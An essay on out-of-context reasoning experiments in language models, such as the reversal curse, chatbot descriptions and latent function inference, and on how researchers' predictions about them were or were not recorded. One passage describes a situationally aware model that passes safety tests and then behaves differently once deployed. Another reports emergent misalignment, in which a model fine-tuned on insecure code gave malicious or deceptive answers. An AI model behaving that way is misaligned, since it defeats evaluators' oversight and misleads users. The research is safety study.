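# What researchers predicted before experiments on out-of-context generalization in language models

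## Out-of-context generalization and the kinds of recorded prediction

Out-of-context generalization is what a language model learns from its training data beyond what the data states. Since 2023 researchers have studied it by training models on small, artificial sets of documents and then asking questions that no single document answers. Some models gave right answers that the researchers had not expected, and some failed at questions that looked trivial. The papers often call such results surprising, but whether people expected something else is harder to establish than the results, because it depends on what they wrote down before the experiment or remember expecting.

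### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

A language model's output depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it is given to respond to. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a small, chosen dataset, which changes the weights again.

In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2024), Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who co-wrote much of the work in this area, uses the function 3x + 1 to explain the difference between the two sources. Suppose a prompt lists input-output pairs, say 4 and 13, then 10 and 31, and asks for the rule. A model can work out that the output rises by 18 while the input rises by 6, so the slope is 3, and that subtracting 3 × 4 from 13 leaves 1. This is in-context reasoning. The evidence is in the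 prompt, and the model can write out its steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

The researcher can instead split the pairs across fine-tuning documents, with a single pair, such as f(4) = 13, in each. The model learns only to predict the output from the input. One pair fits many functions, including x + 9, 2x + 5 and x² − 3. After fine-tuning the model on thousands of these documents, the researcher asks it what f computes, using a new prompt that contains no pairs and allows no written working. A model that answers "3x + 1" must have combined evidence from many documents without writing out the steps.

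Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran this experiment with 19 simple functions. They named each function with six random letters and drew the inputs from between −99 and 98. No training document asked for a definition. Because a model may well answer x + 14 whatever it has learned, they compared how likely it was to give that answer for the right name and for the wrong ones. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions but ignored the name would score 1 in 19 on this comparison.

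In general, researchers start with a hidden fact z (here, the rule) and generate training documents from it, each of which reveals a little of z. They then write test questions in a quite different form, which a model can answer well only if it has learned z.

Researchers have used the term "out-of-context reasoning" in different ways. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, meant the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even when the prompt is not directly related to them. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, emphasizes the reasoning, and uses the term when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and none of that reasoning appears in the text. This includes a model that, without fine-tuning, immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. A combined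 definition that fits the fine-tuning experiments is drawing a conclusion, without written intermediate steps, from facts that were learned in training and do not appear in the prompt.

It is uncertain where the reasoning happens. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described two possible mechanisms, which could work together. The model might retrieve several facts from memory and combine them while it computes an answer, or training might already have merged them into a single fact to retrieve. Neither process is visible in the output, which is probably part of why experts found the results of these experiments hard to predict.

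### Reversal, latent inference and behavioural self-awareness

Reversal experiments test whether a model that has learned a fact in one order can use it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models failed, although a model can answer this kind of reversed question when the fact is in its prompt. The researchers named this failure the reversal curse.

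Latent inference means working out and stating a hidden rule or fact from many training examples, none of which reveals it alone. The function experiment is one example. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, or only on single tosses of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses at 90% confidence, so a few documents could not have been enough.

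Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned in training, without having seen any description of that behaviour in training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also include the ability to predict the behaviour in their definition in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In a typical case, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code can then state that the code it writes is insecure.

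*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result that falls outside these families. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. The result is relevant here because they surveyed other people about it before publishing.

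### Why it matters what people expected

Anyone who chooses a training set is predicting what a model will learn from it, usually without writing the prediction down. A developer who deletes a dangerous fact from the data expects that the model will not infer it from hints in the remaining documents. Treutlein and colleagues say they studied latent inference because a model might do so. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task expects a narrow effect. If people can make such predictions well, reading the data before training is a safeguard. Otherwise, developers discover problems only by testing the finished model, which *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as the current situation.

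Evidence of what researchers expected is one of the few ways to tell which of these is closer to the truth, and researchers already use it. Betley and colleagues see the surprise of people in the field at their first findings as a sign that alignment research is far from being a mature science that can predict when an intervention will go wrong. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, cite the survey and infer an "alarming gap" in understanding.

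The inference is reasonable, but it holds only if the surprise was real and the case is typical. Researchers might correctly predict the results of ninety-nine fine-tuning runs and write a paper only about the hundredth, which surprised them.

### What "surprising" has to specify

Nobody can check the claim "it is surprising that the model can state f" unless it specifies who was surprised, when, and what they expected instead.

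It matters who made a prediction and when, because a specialist in fine-tuning and a newcomer may expect opposite results, and each published result shifts expectations about the next. Someone who had read the 2023 papers had more evidence in 2024 than someone who had not, and might have guessed differently a year earlier.

The alternative is what most accounts leave vague. Before the function experiment a sceptic could have expected any of several outcomes:

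- The model fails even to predict outputs from inputs.
- It predicts outputs well and talks nonsense when asked for the rule.
- It names the right rule 8% of the time, a little above the 1 in 19 that blind picking would give.

All of these predictions would be wrong if the model named the rule in half of its attempts, though by very different margins. If the model did name it 8% of the time, one reader could report that models can do latent inference and another that they basically can't.

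Some papers do state an alternative. Betley and colleagues write that they expected the model to learn only the narrow task. Berglund, Tong and colleagues nearly state one when they point out that a person who learns who the first woman in space was can answer questions about that fact in either direction, so the generalization "seems trivial".

A prediction should also specify the training method, because "models cannot reverse facts" is a different forecast depending on how the models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both the forward and reversed directions, and these models did far better on reversal tasks.

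Failing to predict a result is also different from predicting its opposite. In a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had anticipated emergent misalignment. Most people may never have thought about the question, so his statement doesn't show that they expected the opposite result.

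### Kinds of record, from strongest to weakest

The ranking below depends only on how much of the evidence was already recorded where nobody could revise it when the predictor learned the result.

| Kind of record | Time | Wording | Respondents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped probability | Dated before the result | Exact | Named or identifiable | Yes |
| Blind survey with published wording and tally | Before respondents knew the result | Exact | Counted, often anonymous | Only if the survey asked for one |
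| Informal poll reported later | "Before", on the pollster's word | Lost | Vague | No |
| Stated surprise in a paper | Written after the result | No prediction to quote | The authors, as a group | No |
| Claim after publication that the result was obvious | After the result | Exact, for the claim itself | Usually named | No |

A time-stamped probability might read, "I give a 10% chance that the model will state the right rule in more than half of its attempts," with a date that the forecaster cannot alter. Such a forecast fixes everything in the table and can be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the model succeeds, the 10% forecast scores 0.81, while a 60% forecast would have scored 0.16. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever the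 outcome.

Even with such a record, the forecaster may have seen a pilot run, or made several forecasts and shown people only the accurate one, and one person's forecast is weak evidence of what a field believed. Preregistration, which means depositing the hypotheses, design and analysis plan before the experiment, solves some of these problems.

Chen and colleagues specify a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as flattery of the user, and ask for the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will increase that failure. The increase must be statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause. This rule is set in advance, so no one can decide afterwards what counts. But their forecasters are AI systems, so the scores are not evidence of what people expect.

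Respondents to a blind survey predict the result of an experiment that has already finished. Their answers count as predictions because they don't know the result, whereas a forecast counts because it predates the experiment. If the surveyors publish the questions and the tally, readers can see what respondents were shown and how many got it wrong. The remaining problems come mostly from the surveyors, who know the answer when they write the questions, choose which other outcomes to list, and choose whom to ask. Respondents may also suspect that people only run surveys about surprising results, which would push their guesses towards the strange option. A survey that asks only which outcome people expect, or how surprised they would be, also provides no probabilities to score.

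Informal polls lose much more. A researcher asks some colleagues whether an experiment will work and mentions their answers later, as Evans did in the 2024 interview: he had asked various alignment researchers, and for most of the results they said no. If his memory is right, these were real predictions, made at the right time. But nobody else can recover the question, the number of people or the strength of their doubts. A colleague who thought success 40% likely and one who thought it 2% likely would both have said no, and after a success their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.96. It is also unclear what they took "work" to mean. Evans said in the same interview that he would like harder evidence. (Some predictions leave even less behind. In his 2023 talk Evans told the audience to guess privately whether models could do this kind of reasoning, and those guesses are gone.)

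In the papers themselves, the most common record of a prediction is a statement of surprise, such as "To our surprise" in the abstract of *Taken out of context*. This phrase attributes the surprise to the paper's eight authors, but they may not all have agreed, and they wrote it after they had the result. Readers can't tell from it when the authors held the earlier expectation, how firmly they held it, or whether early runs had already changed it. Authors also have some incentive to present a finding as unexpected. Looser wording, such as "Remarkably" in the abstract of *Connecting the Dots*, is weaker evidence of a prediction because it marks a result as impressive without indicating that anyone had expected a different one.

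The last kind of record is a claim, made after publication, that a result was obvious. These claims often have a named author, exact wording and a date, so they look better documented than an informal poll. But they were made after the result was known, so hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a known outcome was, can distort them even when the person is honest.

Claims that a result was obvious usually come with an explanation, and the explanation can be right even if the result wasn't predictable. Evans's interviewer raised an objection from the forum LessWrong that models already know simple functions, so fine-tuning may only attach a new name to one of them. Evans agreed that something like this could be part of the explanation. He also said that, in general, a possible pathway to a result does not mean a model will use it. A post or email from before the experiment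 that says what would happen would be better evidence that the outcome was obvious than an argument made afterwards. It would count as a recorded prediction, to be judged by how specific it was and how many other predictions its author was making at the time.

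## Stated surprise in the 2023 studies: an unexpected success and a failure found by accident

In September 2023, largely the same team published two papers on out-of-context reasoning. All seven people who wrote the second paper had also worked on the first. The team described a success as surprising in the first paper and a failure in the second. Both papers give detailed results but contain very little about what anyone had expected.

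### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues wrote *Taken out of context* to forecast when models would become situationally aware. A situationally aware model knows that it is a model and can recognize whether it is in testing or deployment. Such a model could pass a safety test and then behave differently once deployed. To pass the test on its first attempt, it would have to recall and act on what it had learned about the test in training, with no examples to copy. The team built a toy version of this task.

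The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The other three extract a name, judge the sentiment of a text, and answer questions incorrectly. The fine-tuning documents described these tasks but contained no examples of the chatbots doing them. The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. For example, if asked how Pangolin would respond to "What's the weather like today?", the model should reply in German, although the prompt doesn't mention German.

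In Experiment 1a, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-175B, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, and it got at most 6% right. The same model without fine-tuning got 2%, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one of the tasks.

After this failure they changed the data in two ways. First, they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), reasoning that the same fact appears in many wordings in real training data. They checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the job. Second, they added three more chatbots that were not in the test, with descriptions and 50 demonstrations each. They hoped the model would learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour.

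| Fine-tuning data | What the question mentions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of each description | The chatbot's name | At most 6% |
| Demonstrations, no paraphrases | The chatbot's name | No better than the 2% baseline |
| Paraphrases, no demonstrations | The chatbot's name | 17% |
| Paraphrases and demonstrations | The chatbot's name | 37% |
| Both, plus documents linking each chatbot to other descriptions of it | Only another description, such as "Latent's AI assistant" | 9% |

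The last row shows the hardest version, in which the model has to combine a document that connects the company Latent to Pangolin with another that connects Pangolin to German. The second document has no keywords in common with the question. LLaMA-13B, a smaller model from Meta, scored the 9%, which is the best result by any model on this version. The other rows show results for GPT-3-175B.

These averages cover seven different tasks. In the 37% condition, GPT-3-175B recited Quokka's sentence almost every time, and gave the right antonym about 70% of the time and the right calling code about 60% of the time. It almost never answered in German, the team's standard example. In the two-document test, scores were close to zero on nearly every task except German. With one prompt, the GPT-3 models answered most questions in German. A model that answered in German half the time and failed at the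 other six tasks would average about 7%. So a forecast that "the model will act as Pangolin" could have been right or wrong depending on the wording of the prompt.

The largest effect came from another experiment, which the team left out of the abstract. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for its outputs. The model wrote film reviews as Pangolin, one of the chatbots, and received up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, it wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model that had not seen the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to write in German. Its average reward stayed just under 1, compared with about 9 for the first model.

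### Which result was the surprise?

In the abstract, "To our surprise" refers to the models' success on "this out-of-context reasoning task". According to the next sentence, they succeed only with data augmentation, which here means the paraphrases, so the surprise can't be about Experiment 1a, where the models failed. It could be about the 17%, the 37%, the German answers in the two-document test, or any success at all. The team doesn't mention surprise again when describing the experiments, so readers can't tell which of these was meant.

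The researchers also give no estimate from before any of the experiments, which matters more than usual because they changed the design halfway through. Suppose one team member had thought standard fine-tuning was 60% likely to work. The failure in Experiment 1a would have surprised this person, who might then have given the paraphrases only a 10% chance and been surprised again when they worked. A colleague who had expected failure from the start would have been surprised only by the later success. Both could honestly have signed an abstract that says "To our surprise", although they began with opposite expectations.

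The event being predicted also changed, from the model passing after standard fine-tuning to the model passing after at least one kind of fine-tuning the team thought of. Only the second happened, but it was much more likely to begin with, and it becomes more likely with every variation a team is willing to try. If each of five variations independently had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 41%. Someone could therefore reasonably have expected each experiment to fail and the project to succeed.

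The team had also seen earlier results that readers have not. They explain in an appendix that they took some of their training settings from a simpler, earlier version of the task, where those settings had worked well. Six of the eight authors contributed to precursors of the chatbot task, and two of them ran unpublished experiments that, according to the list of contributions, advanced the team's understanding. The team may well have been surprised during this earlier work and have expected roughly 17% by the time they ran the published experiment.

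It seems unlikely that anyone predicted the success from a theory. The team left why paraphrases help as a question for future work, and they would probably have mentioned an explanation if they'd had one in advance. I expect most people without one would have been unsure whether the method would work.

### How the team found the reversal curse

The first paper already reports the second paper's main finding. In a list of limitations, the team mention that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict the name when completing "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". More generally, they say, training on "a = b" does not raise the probability a model gives to "b = a". They call this the Curse of Reversal and cite a manuscript in preparation, dated August 2023, whose title names the failure.

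In the contributions statement of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues credit Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland with discovering the effect "while working on" the first paper. The team then designed the experiments that made the effect well known. In the discussion, they write that they "set out to prove a negative result".

The team already knew what they were likely to find, although a larger model or better settings might still have reversed the facts, in which case they would have had to limit their claim. The experiments confirmed a known effect and measured how far it extended, so they don't show whether the team would have predicted it.

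The accidental discovery is some evidence that Balesni and Stickland expected reversal to work, since people often notice a failure because they had assumed success. If they first saw the effect when a model failed a question they had written for some other purpose, they had probably taken reversal for granted. But the contributions statement doesn't describe what they were doing at the time or what they thought would happen.

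Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) posted the paper's introduction online as *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* on 23 September 2023. In the comments, Evans wrote that three concurrent projects had independently discovered the reversal curse in some form, and called it "a basic result once you start exploring this space". This suggests that the effect is easy to find, but not that it is easy to predict.

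### What the reversal experiments measured

For the main experiment, the team used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They divided the facts into three groups of 30. In the first group the name always came before the description, and in the second the description always came first. The third group, used only for training, gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts are often reversible. The team wrote each fact in 30 different ways, because paraphrases had helped in the chatbot experiment, and kept the order the same in every paraphrase of a fact from the first two groups.

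They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models and asked about the one-directional facts in both orders, using wordings that the models had not seen. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. GPT-3-175B scored as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a whole description. The scores in the last column are no better than random names or descriptions would get.

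A model can score zero despite partial learning, since training might make the right name a hundred times more likely without making it the model's first choice. The team therefore gave the models a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) with that of a random name from the dataset. They ran two statistical tests on each of twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. The difference was not significant in any test. In eleven of the twelve models, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, but these results are not independent, because all the models learned the same invented facts.

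The log-probability test makes this outcome much clearer than the chatbot experiment's. Anyone who had predicted even a slight improvement in the reverse direction would have been wrong about these models. In the chatbot experiment, "success" could mean anything from 9% to 37%, so two people with quite different expectations could both have claimed to be right.

The team also tested GPT-4 on real people, without fine-tuning. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times per pair and counted one correct answer as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name.

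The two percentages have different denominators. The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so its score in the first direction on those pairs was necessarily 100%. The researchers consider this experiment tentative because they don't know what GPT-4 saw in training and because OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. They found the same imbalance in Llama-1 models, which had received no such training.

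### What the word "surprising" records

The abstract of *The Reversal Curse* begins with "a surprising failure of generalization". Unlike "To our surprise", this phrase doesn't specify who was surprised. The team may have meant that the failure surprised them, that it would surprise most researchers, or that it ought to surprise readers given the models' other abilities.

The phrase was already in the version they posted in September 2023, so they didn't add it in response to the attention the paper received. They later toned down the abstract by removing the claim that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction" and noting that models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, but they kept the word "surprising".

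The paper does contain two reasons to expect reversal. One is the "seems trivial" comparison with people. But how well people do something is a poor guide to what researchers expected of a language model. The team also qualifies the comparison. It cites psychological studies in which people find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards, although it knows of no effect in humans as stark as the one in its experiment.

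The other reason is that writers often state a fact in both orders, so if "A is B" appears in a body of text, "B is A" is more likely to appear in it too. A model that had fully learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B". This argument is about what a good learner should do, so someone could accept it and still predict that GPT-3 would fail.

The team also sketched a possible reason for the failure. When a model trains on "A is B", the update to its weights depends on how well it predicted B from A, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B. They left a full explanation to future work. Zhu, Huang and colleagues analysed the effect mathematically in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, and Wang and Sun (2026) were still investigating its cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*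 The team had no settled theory from which to predict the result, although some readers said in 2023 that it was to be expected.

The researchers' efforts to make the models succeed might look like better evidence of what they expected, since people rarely work hard at something they think is impossible. They tried 20 combinations of settings on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7B, increased the dataset from 3,600 documents to 40,000, used a different fine-tuning method, and replaced the celebrity descriptions with questions and answers. "Nothing helps", they write. In the question-and-answer version, Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the order matched the training data and below 7% when it didn't.

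However, a team that wants to establish a negative result has to make these attempts whatever it expects, because critics will otherwise say that it didn't try hard enough. One co-author explained in the comments under Berglund and colleagues' post that they had been trying to generate counterexamples to the curse. The sweeps and queries on OpenAI's models also cost only about $100 for each of the first two experiments, so they would have been worth trying even with a 5% chance of success.

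The team presented the paper at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a NeurIPS workshop on the failure modes of large models. The venue suits a result that fell short of expectations, but the team chose it, and wrote the abstract, after seeing the result.

### Looking for an earlier prediction

Neither paper's appendices contain a prediction made before the main results. The closest is a passage in *The Reversal Curse* about work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions to estimate how much a training example affects a model's output. They found that examples with A before B had far more influence on whether a model produced B after A than examples with B before A. Berglund and colleagues write that these findings "would predict" a failure to reverse, and that their own experiment "tests and confirms a closely related prediction".

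This is a prediction in the logical sense, because the second result follows fairly naturally from the first. But the two projects ran at the same time, and the team had already found and measured the effect when they wrote this passage. They don't mention anyone using the influence results to predict beforehand what fine-tuning would show.

The team's choices also suggest some smaller expectations. In an appendix to *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues report adding a worked example to some prompts as a hint that the model should act on the descriptions. With one prompt, the hint lowered GPT-3-175B's score from 34% to 8%. This is probably the clearest case in either paper of a choice having the opposite of its intended effect, but nobody called it surprising. In Experiment 1a, the team trained for up to five passes through the data in case the model needed many, but one pass worked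 better than five. Researchers presumably have many such expectations during a project and record only those that bear on the main finding.

In his talk in December 2023, Evans described the first attempt at the chatbot task as "a complete failure" and said of the reversal experiments that there were "no signs of life at all". He didn't say whether he had expected either result. He compared a result with an earlier expectation only once, when he said that model size seemed to affect out-of-context reasoning "less than we expected". Larger models had scored higher in the chatbot experiment, but they are also better at the same tasks when the instructions are in the prompt, and after roughly adjusting for this he saw little improvement with size. His remark is more informative than "surprising" because it shows that the team had expected a larger effect. He made it after seeing the data, however,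 and didn't say how much larger an effect they had expected.

The team did make public predictions when readers asked about experiments that nobody had run yet. After Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) posted *On measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the forum version of the first paper, a reader asked whether paraphrases help because of their variety or because a few are especially useful, and whether the team had a prediction. In one reply, a team member guessed that repeating the best paraphrases, perhaps 20 or more, would work better than using the full variety, but was "definitely not very confident". The team's other reply was a guess that the best few provided most of the benefit, with a note that someone should test this.

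A similar exchange followed the second paper, when a reader argued that the main experiment showed the limits of fine-tuning more than the limits of the models. The team replied that they expected similar results if they trained a model from scratch with the same facts in its data. The reader disagreed and predicted that order would matter less in that case, and maybe not at all, but only for very strong models, from about GPT-3 upwards.

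These two predictions conflict, and both concern an experiment that someone could run. Within days of the reversal paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that models they had trained from scratch on synthetic data failed completely in the reverse direction. That agrees with the team's prediction, but it doesn't refute the reader's if the models were too small to count as very strong. The one Evans described in his talk was only the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Neither side had specified a model, a probability, or a score that would settle the matter.

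## Claims after publication that the reversal curse was to be expected

Berglund and colleagues posted the first version of the reversal paper on 21 September 2023, and within days readers were publicly arguing about whether the result should have surprised anyone. Some called it obvious and gave reasons, while others admitted they would have guessed wrong. A few also predicted what would make the failure go away. Those predictions were made before the tests, which makes them better evidence of foresight than anything readers wrote about the result itself.

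### Nanda's argument from the mechanism

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside neural networks), made the most detailed case that the failure was to be expected. In a comment under the paper's forum post, he called the result "pretty unsurprising from a mechanistic interpretability perspective" and pointed to a Twitter thread he had written on 24 September.

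His argument is about how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, would recall that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. The model has to recognize the name. "Tom" and "Cruise" are separate tokens, so an early attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
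2. A neuron responds when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one was "Tom". It pushes the model towards "Mary" as the next token, "Lee" as the one after that, and then "Pfeiffer".
3. "Mary" goes straight to the output, and later attention heads carry "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the positions where the model needs them.

The model stores the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer like an entry in a lookup table, filed under Tom Cruise. Answering who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is requires an entry filed under her name. The two entries use different parameters, because recognizing a name depends on early layers and neurons' input weights, while producing one depends on late layers and neurons' output weights. When the model trains on "A is B", the gradient (the signal that determines how each weight changes) strengthens the lookup from A to B but doesn't create one from B to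 A.

The argument explains why the correct name was no more likely than a random one. It also explains why models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, because an attention head can find the sentence and copy its subject, so the model needs no stored entry. Later theory supports the argument's last step. Zhu and colleagues showed that, for certain loss functions and parameters, increasing the weights from token A to token B does not necessarily increase those from B to A, and they checked this on multi-layer transformers. But the cause is still disputed. Wang and Sun conjecture that the failure occurs because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle the representations of different concepts.

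The argument is much weaker as a prediction, because Nanda published it three days after the result. In his comment and thread, he doesn't cite any earlier statement of his own that mentions this outcome. But he didn't claim to have predicted it, and "unsurprising" can simply mean that the result fits what he already believed about transformers.

Someone who had this argument in August 2023 would have needed confidence in its first premise, that a model stores a fact under the tokens of a name, to forecast the failure with confidence. If large models instead stored the fact as a link between two people, usable from either end, the gradient would strengthen the link needed to answer both questions. Nanda wrote that he couldn't see a reasonable way to implement such symmetry, but failing to think of a mechanism is fairly weak evidence that training won't produce one.

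A careless version of the same argument would also have wrongly predicted the result of the 2024 function experiment. Fine-tuning trained the model to produce f(x) from x, not to state the rule, yet models could state it. Nanda's own version avoids this error because it concerns names that switch from input to output, and the function's name is an input in both training and testing. But a forecaster would have had to draw that distinction before seeing either result.

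### Earlier statements of the outcome

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, claims there were earlier predictions. In his newsletter, he called the paper's result shocking but, in historical context, unsurprising. He cited his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, in which he gave reasons to expect that multilayer networks would fail to generalize universal relationships. He also cited a 1988 critique by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that anyone who can understand *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to understand *b* in relation to *a*, and that neural networks don't guarantee this.

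Unlike Nanda's, these statements are dated, and hindsight can't have shaped a book from 2001. But they are less specific than Marcus suggests. Understanding both "a is taller than b" and "b is taller than a" is a different ability from inferring one fact from another after training. Marcus's general argument is that systems without explicit variables can't generalize beyond their training examples. Someone who applied it in early 2023 would have correctly predicted the reversal failure, but would probably also have predicted that the models couldn't reverse invented facts in a prompt, which they do easily.

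A remark by another commenter under Berglund and colleagues' post is a better lead. This commenter had wondered about the phenomenon ever since the ROME paper, an earlier study of how to edit the facts stored in a language model, mentioned it. So at least one reader had seen the effect described in print before September 2023. Another reader had once been puzzled when ChatGPT denied that the physicist Ed Witten had won a Fields Medal and then included him in its list of the 1990 winners. These observations gave anyone who knew of them good grounds for predicting the reversal curse, but apparently nobody wrote down such a prediction.

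### Readers who would have guessed wrong

Evans wrote in the same thread that he had talked to a number of AI researchers before publication and that "many of them were surprised". He told Marcus much the same, adding that some had thought models couldn't have such a basic limitation. His wording suggests that these researchers were reacting to the result, and he didn't report asking them for a prediction first.

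One commenter wrote that they would have "confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models". They reasoned that training compresses text into abstractions, so a model should store the link between Tom Cruise and his mother in a form that it can turn back into language in many ways. The commenter concluded that language models either are more like "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text without understanding it, or have much stranger internal models of the world than expected.

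Dweomite, another commenter, objected to the paper's logic, arguing that "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple" and that people probably reverse facts about chancellors and composers by using specific knowledge of what those titles mean. But Dweomite also admitted to never having considered the question before, and would probably have guessed that models could reverse such facts.

These statements were also made after the result was known, but hindsight bias would have made it seem more predictable, so they are perhaps a little more credible than a claim that the result was obvious.

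Other commenters treated the result as evidence about larger theories. One thought it counted against the idea that a language model simply simulates a person, since a simulated person who knew that A is B could easily answer the reversed question, but allowed that this idea might be a straw man. The commenter leogao took the result as a warning about how people interpret a model's internal representations. A model that seems to have a single concept of truth, leogao argued, may have separate circuits for "this text makes an incorrect claim" and "this text has the wrong answer selected". Leogao compared this to a denormalized database that stores a separate copy of an address for each member of a family, so that changing one copy does not change the others.

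Nanda and leogao make similar arguments, both of which imply that models store what people regard as one fact in several places. They differ on whether this was already known. Readers who found the result informative evidently hadn't been sure of it.

### Forecasts about reversed text and two-way models

One commenter, apparently the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asked Nanda why the team hadn't tried reversing the text during pretraining. Designers choose to have ordinary language models predict each token from the ones before it. A model also trained on reversed text would often see B before A. The commenter expected this to have little downside, even if developers reversed half the inputs at random.

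The replies under Berglund and colleagues' post agreed about the outcome:

- One expected it to work, because it was like adding an equal number of "B is A" sentences to the data, which would "obviously work".
- Max H, the reader who had disagreed with the team about pretraining, had suggested training on a word-by-word reversal of every document and expected that this would work. If it didn't, Max H thought, some slightly more sophisticated training process would.
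- A co-author of the paper, whose account is now anonymous, thought that training backwards "would likely fix this".

Bidirectional models, such as BERT, use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. The same co-author also predicted that these models would probably not have the reversal curse, because they have to predict the missing word in "_ is B" as well as in "A is _".

Later comments confirm that these were real forecasts. Gwern complained that everyone expected reversed training to fix the failure but nobody had checked, then later edited the comment to add that reversed training seemed to work. Gwern also came back to the thread to post a list of studies from late 2023 and 2024.

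None of the forecasters gave a probability or said what score would count as a fix. They also disagreed about what a fix would mean. In a reply, the forecaster who expected reversed text to work called it a way of side-stepping the problem. The co-author defined the reversal curse as the failure to infer "B is A" from documents in which B never comes before A. By that definition, training on reversed text can't fix the curse, because it adds documents in which B does come before A.

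This also explains why the forecasters seem to disagree with Nanda, who wrote in his thread that he couldn't think of a way to fix the failure. He wanted a model that learns a fact in both directions from seeing it in one, while the forecasters were asking whether a change in training would let a model answer the reversed question.

### What the tests found

By November 2023, researchers were testing the idea behind the BERT forecast. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed that next-token training contributes to the failure, and designed a comparison with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Gwern cited this work and Yang and Wang's comparison of BERT and GPT models as showing that the reversal curse is much weaker in bidirectional models.

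Golovneva and colleagues tested reversed text in March 2024, when they published their reverse-training method. They split each training text into chunks, reversed the order of the chunks, and trained models on both the original and the reversed text. A chunk could be a token, a word, an entity's name, or a random number of tokens. When they fine-tuned models on fictitious facts, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to between 70% and 100%. In pretraining, the method also greatly reduced the reversal curse on real-world facts.

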